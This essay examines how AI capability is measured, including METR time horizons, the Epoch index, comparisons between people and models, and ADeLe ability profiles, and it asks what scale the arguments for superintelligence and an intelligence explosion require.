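Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are therefore (h/t) to the power β. When β is 1, a model's odds are 2 to 1 on tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and 4 to 1, an 80% chance, on tasks a quarter as long, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. When β is 0.5, its 80% horizon is a sixteenth of its 50% horizon.

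This is a two-parameter model like Epoch AI's, but it has a slope for each AI system instead of each test, and its measure of difficulty is based on time instead of the AI systems' scores.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours. Globaia reports that the longest horizon is roughly 17 hours, from April 2026. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a range the strongest systems have now reached. As of early October, METR's latest logged update was from 8 May.

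Hours form a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that one model's horizon is twice another's, but the ratio is between task lengths. METR cautions that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for two hours or do everything a person can do in two hours. METR (2026) adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A model might need half as many human interventions, but each one may take more work because the remaining failures are more complicated. Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

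METR's time horizons also depend on the people it timed. If everyone had taken twice as long, all horizons would double and their ratios would stay the same. But with slower people, the slowdown might be proportionally greater on longer tasks. If each time t became t to the power 1.2, a horizon twice as long as another would become 2.3 times as long. Comparisons between numbers of doublings would still hold, because this change multiplies every such number by 1.2.

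A different definition of the horizon can be far more sensitive to how well people perform. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from a version that sets the horizon where the success curves of the AI and of people intersect. It reports that the same calculation would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes if well-paid people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks.

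The shape of the fitted curve also matters, though less. When METR (2026) fitted a range of reasonable alternative curves to the results of Claude Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Leaving out the public tasks had a similar effect, reducing the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7.

A model's 50% horizon can fall when it does better on some tasks and no worse on the others. METR showed this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, including some it had failed. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. The unexpected failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, which kept it above 50% for longer, and removing them made the curve steeper.

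The 50% horizon can therefore violate dominance, which even an ordinal scale of capability must respect. One remedy is to give all models the same slope, which also makes their 50% and 80% horizons rank them in the same order. Of the alternatives METR tried, this one best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks.

### Lewis's argument

In August 2026 the researcher Gregory Lewis argued that none of these measures is an interval scale of capability. A test score is loosely connected to how well a system answers the questions, which is in turn loosely connected to the ability we care about. The order of scores can still match the order of abilities. If I do better than you on a mathematics test, I'm probably better at mathematics. But if I get 6 out of 10 and you get 4, we wouldn't conclude that I'm 50% better, or that the gap between us is twice the gap between you and someone who gets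 3. Differences in score would measure differences in ability only if both connections were almost exact laws.

Lewis's main objection to the Epoch index is that it assumes every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. He thinks that replacing the logistic curve with another one for every benchmark would change only details, such as the gap between two successive versions of a model. Letting the shape differ between benchmarks would matter more. In the earlier example of three models, we used the lower half of the new benchmark's curve to set its slope, and the upper half to measure the third model's lead. If the true curve is half as steep above 50% as below it, that lead is twice as large, and progress sped up instead of staying steady. With no restriction on the shapes, we get something like Mokken scaling, which gives only an order.

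This matters more because benchmarks are not a random sample of tasks. People design them to separate current models and stop using them when models score near 100%. Scores could keep rising at the same pace even if capability were levelling off, provided each new benchmark separated models across a narrower range than the last. They could also rise steadily while capability accelerated, if new benchmarks covered wider and wider ranges. The fit can distinguish these cases from steady progress only by relying on the common curve.

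Time horizons have less of this problem, because minutes have a meaning outside the test. Lewis objects that capability can't plausibly be linear in minutes. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were linear in minutes, the 426 minutes gained in that one update would be more progress than all AI research had made up to Opus 4.5.

On a logarithmic scale, the same update looks ordinary, at about 1.3 doublings compared with about 13 between GPT-2, which had a horizon of about two seconds, and Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the logarithm is closer to the ordinary idea of ability, because the time people need grows roughly exponentially as a task becomes harder. A child may need weeks to work out something that a mathematician sees in a minute, but we wouldn't normally call the mathematician thousands of times better at mathematics. Horizons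 also rise almost exponentially with the plain share of METR's tasks that a model completes, doubling with about every six additional percentage points.

The comparison between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is less secure than it looks, because on METR's private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 431 minutes, which is not twice that of Opus 4.5. But the argument holds without this pair, since any doubling adds more minutes than all earlier progress. It shows that we must give up either the linear reading of minutes or some strong intuitions about progress. Lewis admits that the intuitions could be wrong, as our eyes and ears also respond roughly to the logarithm of light and sound intensity. And rejecting the linear reading doesn't establish that doublings are equal steps in capability.

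METR had already replied in part in January 2026, saying that it regards the long-run doubling rate as the important result and the exact horizon of any one model as much less important. That rate describes task lengths and requires no assumption about capability. Epoch AI's claim that equal jumps are equally impressive is more open to challenge. It could be true, but a good fit to the scores does not confirm it.

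### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The claim that AI progress sped up in 2024 assumes that equal differences in score represent equal amounts of progress, and the evidence for it comes from the same measures. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best index scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change. With the same method, the estimate for time horizons was a 40% acceleration in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons* gives a larger change, from about threefold growth a year before 2024 to about tenfold, which means that the number of doublings a year rose by a factor of about 2.

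Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It later reported that, on the three measures that showed an acceleration, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted new results best. It warns that all three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, which makes models easier to train.

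Lewis offers a different explanation. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as the reasoning models. On average, the benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of the older ones. WeirdML, the one measure in Epoch AI's report that showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a shallow slope.

Time horizons might share the problem, because METR's tasks come from several collections. The shortest tasks are single actions, while most of the others require many steps. If a task takes ten steps and any mistake causes failure, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate on the task from 35% to 60%. Steady progress on single steps would then look faster once the measured horizon depended mostly on the longer tasks. Lewis finds that scores began to rise faster at about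 the point where models had mastered the short tasks. This would also explain why removing failures on short tasks lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6.

Steeper slopes alone can't produce a false acceleration in the Epoch index, because the fit converts each benchmark's scores using that benchmark's own slope. The slopes would have to be wrong or the curves would have to differ in shape. That is quite possible, but Lewis hasn't shown that it happened and calls the case far from conclusive. The WeirdML result fits both accounts, since Epoch AI can attribute it to the limits on models' tools and attempts. A better test would be a benchmark with a shallow slope, no such limits, and scores from well before 2024.

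Suppose, though, that every model's position in the order is correct, and that the order is all we have. The best horizon in the data Epoch AI used was 5.4 minutes in March 2023, 18.7 minutes in June 2024 and 137 minutes in September 2025. These dates are about 15 months apart, so we can compare the two gains directly:

| Scale | First 15 months | Next 15 months | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
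| Minutes | 13 | 119 | 8.9 |
| Doublings | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Logarithm of the logarithm of minutes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

Epoch AI took logarithms before testing for acceleration, so its analysis corresponds to the second row. Nobody proposes the third row as a scale of capability, but an order alone gives no reason to prefer the other two rows over it.

A claim about speed holds under any increasing transformation of the scale if it compares how long two developers took to cross the same stretch. In Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, OpenAI took 11 months to get from its first model at or above the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its first at or above the level of GPT-5. Google took 14 months. Anthropic took almost 20, or 17 if we count Opus 4.5, which was 0.03 points below GPT-5's level.

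Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. Calculating the lag in months requires only that the index put models in the right order, while interpreting the 8-point gap as an amount of capability also requires that each point represent the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale.

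The best models as a group cross each stretch of the scale only once, so this kind of comparison can't be made for the 2024 acceleration. Epoch AI's more recent figures are 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. But the record-setting reasoning models start at 136.6 points and the non-reasoning ones end at 137.6, so the two trends share only about one point of the scale. The number of new records per year would stay the same under any order-preserving transformation of the scale, but it mostly reflects how often companies release models, since a company could release the same improvement as one large update or as a hundred small ones.

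If an index only ranks models, we can say that the best models kept improving through 2024, but not that they improved faster. We can still make a narrower claim without a scale of capability, which is that the length of the METR tasks that models could complete began doubling in less time. This claim assumes that time is the right way to measure tasks and that METR's short and long tasks can properly be combined. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four trends to these lengths and found that they matched past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

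These questions now affect how outsiders judge AI companies. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of whether AI research at Anthropic was accelerating. According to Globaia, METR estimated that progress there had about doubled. The benchmark trend in that assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. *Epoch AI*, a profile of the research group, explains that Anthropic added many internal benchmarks and that few results link them to the public ones, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. If the added benchmarks have differently shaped curves, that alone could change the trend.

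### What thermometers had

Temperature measurement once had similar problems. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people want to measure, so thermometers that use them have a limited range, much as a benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or all score 100%. Fluids also expand unevenly, so assigning values to the freezing and boiling points of water doesn't make the degrees between them equal. Similarly, assigning scores of 130 and 150 to two models doesn't make the index points equal.

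Lewis, who cites Hasok Chang's history *Inventing Temperature*, credits the eventual success to repeated rounds of improving instruments and theory together. In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers without assuming that any of them was right, by checking whether those of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, which was a reason to trust air thermometers more.

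William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature in a way that didn't depend on any fluid. An ideal engine takes in heat from something hot, turns some of it into work, and gives out the rest to something cold. Thomson defined the ratio of the hot temperature to the cold one as the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given out. If the engine takes in 500 joules and gives out 400, the temperatures are in the ratio 5 to 4, as with 375 and 300 kelvin. Any ideal engine working between the same two temperatures gives the same ratio, whatever it is made of.

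AI has no equivalent of this theory. Lewis mentions one possible starting point, the regular fall in a language model's error at predicting text as developers use more computing power. But halving that error doesn't make a model twice as good at anything else. One reader replied to Lewis that people had learned to measure and predict other complicated things before, and temperature is a fair example. But learning to measure temperature took a long time, and AI benchmarks offer few reference points that stay the same from year to year.

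Researchers could apply Regnault's test without waiting for a theory, by fitting the Epoch index separately to two halves of its benchmarks and comparing the gaps between the same models. If the ratios between gaps were the same in both halves, the index's intervals would be more believable. But AI measurement starts from a worse position than thermometry did. Mercury and alcohol thermometers may differ on how much hotter one bath is than another, but they both show the same bath as hotter, whereas the order of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reverses when only the software benchmarks are counted.

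## Whether people and AI systems fit on one scale

People differ from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 far more than the two models differ from each other. Yet saying that an AI system has reached "human level" puts it on the same scale as people, and so does adding a line for expert performance to a plot of models' scores. Both comparisons depend on a property that psychologists call measurement invariance.

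### Measurement invariance

A test is invariant between two groups if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of success on each task, whichever group they belong to. In the Rasch model, where the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty, invariance requires every task to have the same difficulty for both groups. We can't check this directly, because if every task were one unit harder for people than for AI systems, the results would look exactly as if people were one unit less able. But we can check whether the differences in difficulty between tasks are the same for both groups. If task y is one unit harder than task x for people, it should also be one unit harder than x for AI systems.

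Whether they do can depend on the link function. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, includes questions about relations, such as which object is closer, and questions about thresholds, such as how many objects are near. The log-odds here follow from its percentages:

| | Relations | Thresholds | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.2% | 71.3% | 15.9 | 1.01 |
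| GPT-6 Astra | 94.2% | 85.6% | 8.6 | 1.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89.5% | 80.6% | 8.9 | 0.72 |

*FlowBench* concludes that people and models have different strengths, because the models' scores drop less than people's on threshold questions. In log-odds, however, these questions are harder by the same amount for people and GPT-6 Astra, so invariance holds for that pair. With a normal curve instead of a logistic one, GPT-6 Astra's drop would be about 11% smaller than people's. The comparison is also rough, because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

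No choice of curve can remove a reversal, in which people find task x easier than task y and AI systems find y easier than x. Suppose people score 90% on everyday tasks and 40% on specialist ones, while a system scores 60% and 90%. On a test with equal numbers of each, the system scores 75% and people score 65%. On a test with four everyday tasks for every specialist one, the system scores 66% and people score 80%. Whether the system is "above human level" therefore depends on the mix of tasks in the test.

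Psychologists find a general factor in people's test scores, and Ilić and Gignac found one among language models. It is tempting to conclude that both groups vary along the same dimension. But suppose three people and three models have these scores:

| | Task x | Task y |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 30 |
| Models | 10, 20, 30 | 70, 80, 90 |

Within each group, the two tasks correlate perfectly and form a Guttman scale. Across all six test-takers, the correlation is −0.86, and no person can be ranked against any model, because each does better on a different task. In both groups, ten more points on x go with ten more on y, so the factor has the same effect in each. Similar loadings are therefore not enough to put people and models on one scale. The relative difficulty of the tasks must also be the same for both groups.

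### Putting people on the Epoch index

In September 2026, researchers extended the Epoch index to people. They used benchmark scores to estimate the capability of nine groups, from average adults to committees of experts, as they did for models.

A single scale could not fit both people and AI models across all the benchmarks. Most people score almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. One number per test-taker can't put people above those models on one benchmark and below them on the other. The researchers got a common scale only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which removed tasks on which people had the advantage.

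The researchers then gave each test-taker four abilities. In this version, a benchmark has a positive weight for each ability, and the expected score depends on the weighted sum of abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty. An S-shaped curve converts the result into a percentage, starting from the score that guessing would earn. The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

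| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | above every group of people |
| Agentic capabilities | software engineering, remote work | about level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | below people, but no leading model had taken the tests that define this axis |

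The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than the single axis. It also produced several comparisons with human level instead of one. These comparisons still need careful interpretation, because the science axis measures broad recall more than the ability to do research. Experts in the relevant field scored only 43% on one set of chemistry questions, while the best model scored 81%.

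The data alone did not determine the axes. The table of test-takers and benchmarks was only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker, and repeated runs of the fitting procedure found different axes. The researchers had to assume that more expert groups are at least as good as less expert ones on every axis, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones.

Even then, four of the ten runs fit the scores as well as the others but placed people differently, with the best models still below the average person on fluid intelligence. So whether AI had reached the average human level on abstract puzzles depended on which of two equally good fits was used. Both fits also assume that each benchmark has the same weights and difficulty for people as for models. That assumption is more plausible with four axes than with one, but using four axes doesn't test it.

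### Questions chosen because people find them easy

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, selected tasks in the opposite direction. They wrote questions that people should find easy and kept a question if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants.

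The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same models averaged 86%. This drop needn't mean that the models lack an ability, since someone with an independent 97% chance on each try would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. People would also lose points under this requirement, so comparing them with models is fair only if both have to meet it.

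The type of error is more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. Models that can solve research problems in mathematics still miscount mugs, and this kind of reversal breaks a common scale. But because the benchmark's questions were selected for being ones that models fail, it can show only that such tasks exist, not how common they are. Leaving human-friendly benchmarks out of an index and collecting questions that models fail both determine in advance how people will compare.

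Human baselines can be unreliable even when the tasks are suitable. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants. SimpleBench once reported that people outperformed every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed out that statement. If individual scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the nine-person average would have a standard error of over three points, so the 1.8-point lead over Claude Fable could have been due to chance.

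### Levels based on the world's population

Nine volunteers, or a group of graduate students, are a poor stand-in for humanity. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to define difficulty by the share of the whole world's population that would succeed. A task's level is

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of people who would succeed, and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, one person in ten can do a task at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in a thousand at level 3. An AI system's level on each ability would then show how rare its performance is among people.

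Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate p. They gave each model a question, the success rate of the people who had tried it, and a description of those people. They checked the method by having the models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On ICAR, a set of reasoning questions, the predictions correlated with the full sample's actual results at 0.92 to 0.98, but the subgroup's unadjusted results already correlated with them at about 0.95.

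The language models made the estimates worse on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. Their predictions correlated at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted results. The world estimates are probably even less reliable, because extrapolating to the whole world is a larger step than extrapolating from part of a sample to all of it.

Romero and colleagues describe their levels as a ratio scale. This is reasonable for rarity, because level 0 means that everyone succeeds and changing the base only changes the unit. But equal steps in rarity needn't be equal steps in ability. If height follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the cutoff for the tallest hundredth of people is 7.3 cm above the cutoff for the tallest tenth, but the cutoff for the tallest thousandth is only another 5.3 cm higher. We can make this comparison because we also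 measure height in centimetres, whereas rarity is our only measure of reasoning.

The levels also fit AI systems only if tasks that fewer people can do are harder for AI too. Romero and colleagues point out that both people and models succeed less often as tasks such as addition and anagrams get harder. This supports a correlation, which is weaker than invariance. GPQA and ARC-AGI show that the assumption can fail badly across different abilities, which is one reason to measure each ability separately.

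### ADeLe and ability profiles

The most developed system for doing so is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate every question on 18 rubrics, from level 0 to level 5 and above. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

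To estimate a model's ability on one dimension, Zhou and colleagues take the questions at each level and discard any that demand a higher level on another dimension. Otherwise, a model might fail a chemistry question because the logic is difficult. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time.

About 3,800 questions remained for knowledge of natural sciences. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B averaged 62% on them, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Repeating the hardest questions hundreds of times would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. A new model's release can change a principal component but not this estimate, which uses no other model's results.

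Ability profiles can explain scores that otherwise look contradictory. A small DeepSeek reasoning model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scores 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand levels 2 and 1 on those dimensions, but only 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems that often demand level 4 or 5. Both benchmarks are meant to measure mathematical reasoning, so neither score alone shows how well the model reasons.

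### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. They measured accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. For comparison, they trained predictors on the text of the questions, and Zhou and colleagues also tried a single rating of each question's overall difficulty:

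| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summaries of the questions' words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The ADeLe ratings did at least as well as every alternative, and their advantage over the text-based predictors grew as the questions became less familiar. Their advantage over a single difficulty rating fell from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on new benchmarks. On the new benchmarks, a single rating per question therefore gave most of the improvement over guessing, though using several ratings gave more.

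These predictors learned from the questions' ratings and each model's past results, without using the model's ability profile. Zhou and colleagues also tested the profiles more directly. They compared a model's 18 abilities with a question's 18 demands, converted each difference into a chance of success, and averaged these chances together with a figure for how easy the answer was to guess. The best version, which used an average from Fourati's family with a power of 0.25, scored about 0.76. The profile predicts success fairly well, but it loses some of the information in the model's results.

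The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest was OpenAI's o1. The collection has few good questions at level 5 or above, so measuring the leading models of late 2026 would require harder questions and probably higher levels.

### Are the levels ordinal, interval or ratio?

Zhou and colleagues describe ADeLe's levels as ratio scales. They have good evidence that the levels are ordered. On questions where a given dimension was the highest demand, or tied for highest, success fell as that dimension's level rose. The only exception was spatial reasoning, for which the benchmarks have few demanding questions.

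Equal intervals are harder to defend. According to Romero and colleagues, each ADeLe level was meant to be about ten times as rare among people as the level below. When they estimated the actual factor, it varied widely:

| Dimension | Estimated factor per level |
|---|---|
| Volume (length of the task) | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
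| Comprehension and expression | about 1 |

A factor of 1 means that people find higher-level questions no harder than lower-level ones. These figures depend on the language models' uncertain estimates for the world's population, but the differences are large. If the figures are even roughly right, one level of attention is not the same size as one level of knowledge, so a system with abilities of 4.3 in logic and 3.9 in attention isn't necessarily better at logic. The factor is also an average over a dimension's levels, so it doesn't show that the steps within that dimension are equal.

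A ratio scale would further require "twice the logical reasoning" to mean something beyond having twice the number on the rubric. High ability estimates also depend on the fitting method. The questions stop at level 5 or a little above, so Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume that every model fails, and give it half of the total weight in the fit. An estimated ability of 6 therefore depends partly on that assumption.

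The levels are best treated as ordinal within each dimension, with equal intervals as a goal for later versions. Ordinal profiles are still useful, because we only need to rank a question's level and a model's ability on the same scale to see that the question requires more logic than the model has.

### What profiles cost

A profile doesn't require weighting the abilities, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. Zhou and colleagues found that large models tended to lead in knowledge, while reasoning models, including small ones, did especially well in logic and in understanding other minds. If a large model is better than a small one in knowledge but worse in logic, their profiles don't rank either above the other.

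Measurement error makes this worse as the number of dimensions grows. If one model were better on all 18, but each estimate had an independent 5% chance of ranking the two models in the wrong order, all 18 estimates would rank the better model first only about 40% of the time. A developer choosing one model or a regulator setting one threshold would still need weights or a rule about which dimensions matter.

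People also have to choose the dimensions. Hendrycks and colleagues used ten areas, the human extension of the Epoch index used four axes, and ADeLe used 18 rubrics. ADeLe counts two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably require a lot of one and little of the other. Algebra and geometry would also count as distinct under this rule, so it allows almost endless subdivision.

Predictive accuracy can rule out some lists of dimensions, but it doesn't single out ADeLe's. Ratings based on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals, scored only 0.66 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.84 for ADeLe. But six of ADeLe's dimensions, including one for how easily a question can be guessed, scored only 0.01 to 0.03 below the full set. The most useful dimensions also varied by model. Logical reasoning ranked second for predicting the Llama models' results but wasn't in the top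 ten for DeepSeek's. Zhou and colleagues take this as a reason to keep the full list, since a shorter one chosen for today's models might not suit later ones. It also means that a list that works well for language models may not be the right one for comparing them with people.

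## What arguments about superintelligence and self-improvement need

The best-known arguments about superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity that machines could have far more of than people do. Most of these arguments still hold in some form if people and AI systems don't fit on one scale, because they often require only dominance, or an ordering on one particular ability.

### Definitions of superintelligence

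In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine outperforms every person at every intellectual activity, so we can rank it above them without deciding how much mathematics counts compared with poetry. "Far" means that the margin must be large on each activity, but we can judge each margin separately.

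*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a looser definition, given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, under which a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This allows exceptions, so somebody has to choose the domains and count them. A machine without physical skills might qualify if those skills count as one domain out of twenty, but not if they count as ten out of thirty.

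Unlike dominance, leading in nearly every domain isn't transitive. Suppose ten systems rank in order from 1 to 10 in the first domain, and in each subsequent domain the top system from the previous ranking moves to the bottom. System 1 then beats system 2 in nine of the ten domains, system 2 beats system 3 in nine, and so on, but system 10 also beats system 1 in nine. A series of machines, each better than the last at nearly everything, could therefore return to the first machine.

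Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a reference page on AI alignment, describes a superintelligence as better than every person on every cognitive problem. This definition is too strict for very easy tasks. No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, for example, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. Dominance avoids this difficulty because it only requires the machine to be at least as good on every problem and better on at least one.

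Chalmers's definition needs more than dominance, because it requires a machine to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. If a mouse scores 1, the person 10 and the machine 15, the machine falls short. If we stretch the top of the scale so that the machine scores 30, it qualifies, although the order of the three is the same. We could avoid comparing these gaps by naming things that the machine must be able to do and no person can.

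### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Chalmers turns this into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be a machine more intelligent than any person.
2. Each such machine will create one significantly more intelligent than itself, unless something such as a disaster or a lack of motivation prevents it.
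3. Enough of these steps will produce superintelligence.

"Significantly" means by at least δ, the gap in intelligence between the first such machine and its creator. Intelligence is therefore a quantity in the second and third premises. Chalmers notes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He also accepts that steps of size δ might never add up to superintelligence, however many there are. He suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. If each machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as the last, reaching that multiple takes 49 generations.

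That version needs a ratio scale. As a safeguard, Chalmers allows only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions, but intuitions about how much more intelligent one system is than another are a weak foundation.

An ordinal scale is enough if we only ask whether self-improvement reaches a given level. Suppose AI systems are ranked by their ability to design AI systems, and each one builds the best designer it can. If every designer at or below the target level builds a better one, and the new designer's level changes continuously with the old one's, then successive designers must eventually pass the target. Otherwise, their levels would approach a limit at or below the target, and a designer at that limit could build nothing better than itself, which contradicts the first assumption.

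Rescaling ability changes the size of the steps, but not the number of generations or whether there is a ceiling. Chalmers gives an example of diminishing returns in which successive improvements are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. These compound to a ceiling about 21% above the starting level. Whether this ceiling stops the explosion depends on what a designer just below it can do.

### An explosion without intelligence

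Successive AIs could get better at designing AI without getting better at anything else. Chalmers deals with this by replacing intelligence with two capacities. The first, G, is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. The second, H, is a capacity we care about. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

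Chalmers requires only a loose connection between G and H. For any level of H, however high, some level of G must guarantee it. This condition requires that the levels of each capacity can be ordered, but not that the gaps between levels can be compared. It can also hold for just one type of system, as long as that type can keep producing better versions of itself.

An even weaker connection is enough: G can accompany the ability to create systems that have H, rather than H itself. For example, an excellent AI designer might know little medicine but be able to build a system that knows a great deal. With the ordinal version of self-amplification, the argument becomes that AI designers can keep building better designers up to some level, and that designers at that level have the other abilities in question or can build systems that do.

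### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much further improvement an AI system gets from each improvement in its own abilities. He compares this with a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first reactor, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Neutrons can be counted, so k doesn't depend on a choice of scale.

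Yudkowsky uses k as a metaphor for three views of self-improvement in intelligence. It could fizzle out (k below 1), continue at roughly the pace of economic growth (k slightly above 1) or explode (k well above 1). Arbital describes an explosion as a period when each amount of self-improvement triggers a larger amount. To compare two amounts, we need a scale with meaningful intervals. If the scale only ranks systems, we could choose scores that make the second gain twice the first, equal to it or half as large.

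Bostrom's model has the same problem. Thorstad explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the model sets the growth rate of intelligence equal to the effort put into improving a system, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If both gains took the same effort, recalcitrance would halve, stay constant or double, depending on which of these scores we chose.

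Continuous growth can be just as misleading. Suppose that capability C starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square:

dC/dt = C²

The solution is C = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. But if we measure the same history by 1 − 1/C, we get 1 − (1 − t), which is just t. The explosion has become a straight line:

| Time | C | Base-2 logarithm of C | 1 − 1/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
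| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.875 | 8 | 3 | 0.875 |

The columns describe the same systems on the same dates. If the system at time 0.75 is the first to write better software than any person, that is true on all three scales. To know whether anything dramatic happens as time 1 approaches, we have to know what systems at each level can do.

### Growth in physical and economic units

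An explosion in computing speed doesn't depend on the scale in this way, because operations per second have a natural zero. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who run as programs on the computers they design. If each doubling of speed takes them 18 months of work, the first takes 18 calendar months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and the whole series adds up to 36 months.

If speed rises continuously, we get the same equation as before. Speed grows in proportion to itself for each month the researchers experience, and the number of months they experience per calendar month is proportional to speed, so speed grows in proportion to its square. We could still plot 1 − 1/C, but that quantity would no longer be a number of operations per second. Yudkowsky doesn't trust the 36 months as an estimate, since physical limits would intervene, but he thinks such researchers would make progress much faster.

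We can also give returns on reinvestment a physical meaning. Suppose AI researchers improve their own software, and each doubling of its efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many of them. If the first doubling takes a year, what follows depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last:

| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | Years for the first four doublings | Result |
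|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 | speeds up, with no limit to the doublings within 4 years |
| 2 times | 1, 1, 1, 1 | steady doubling |
| 3 times | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 | slows down |

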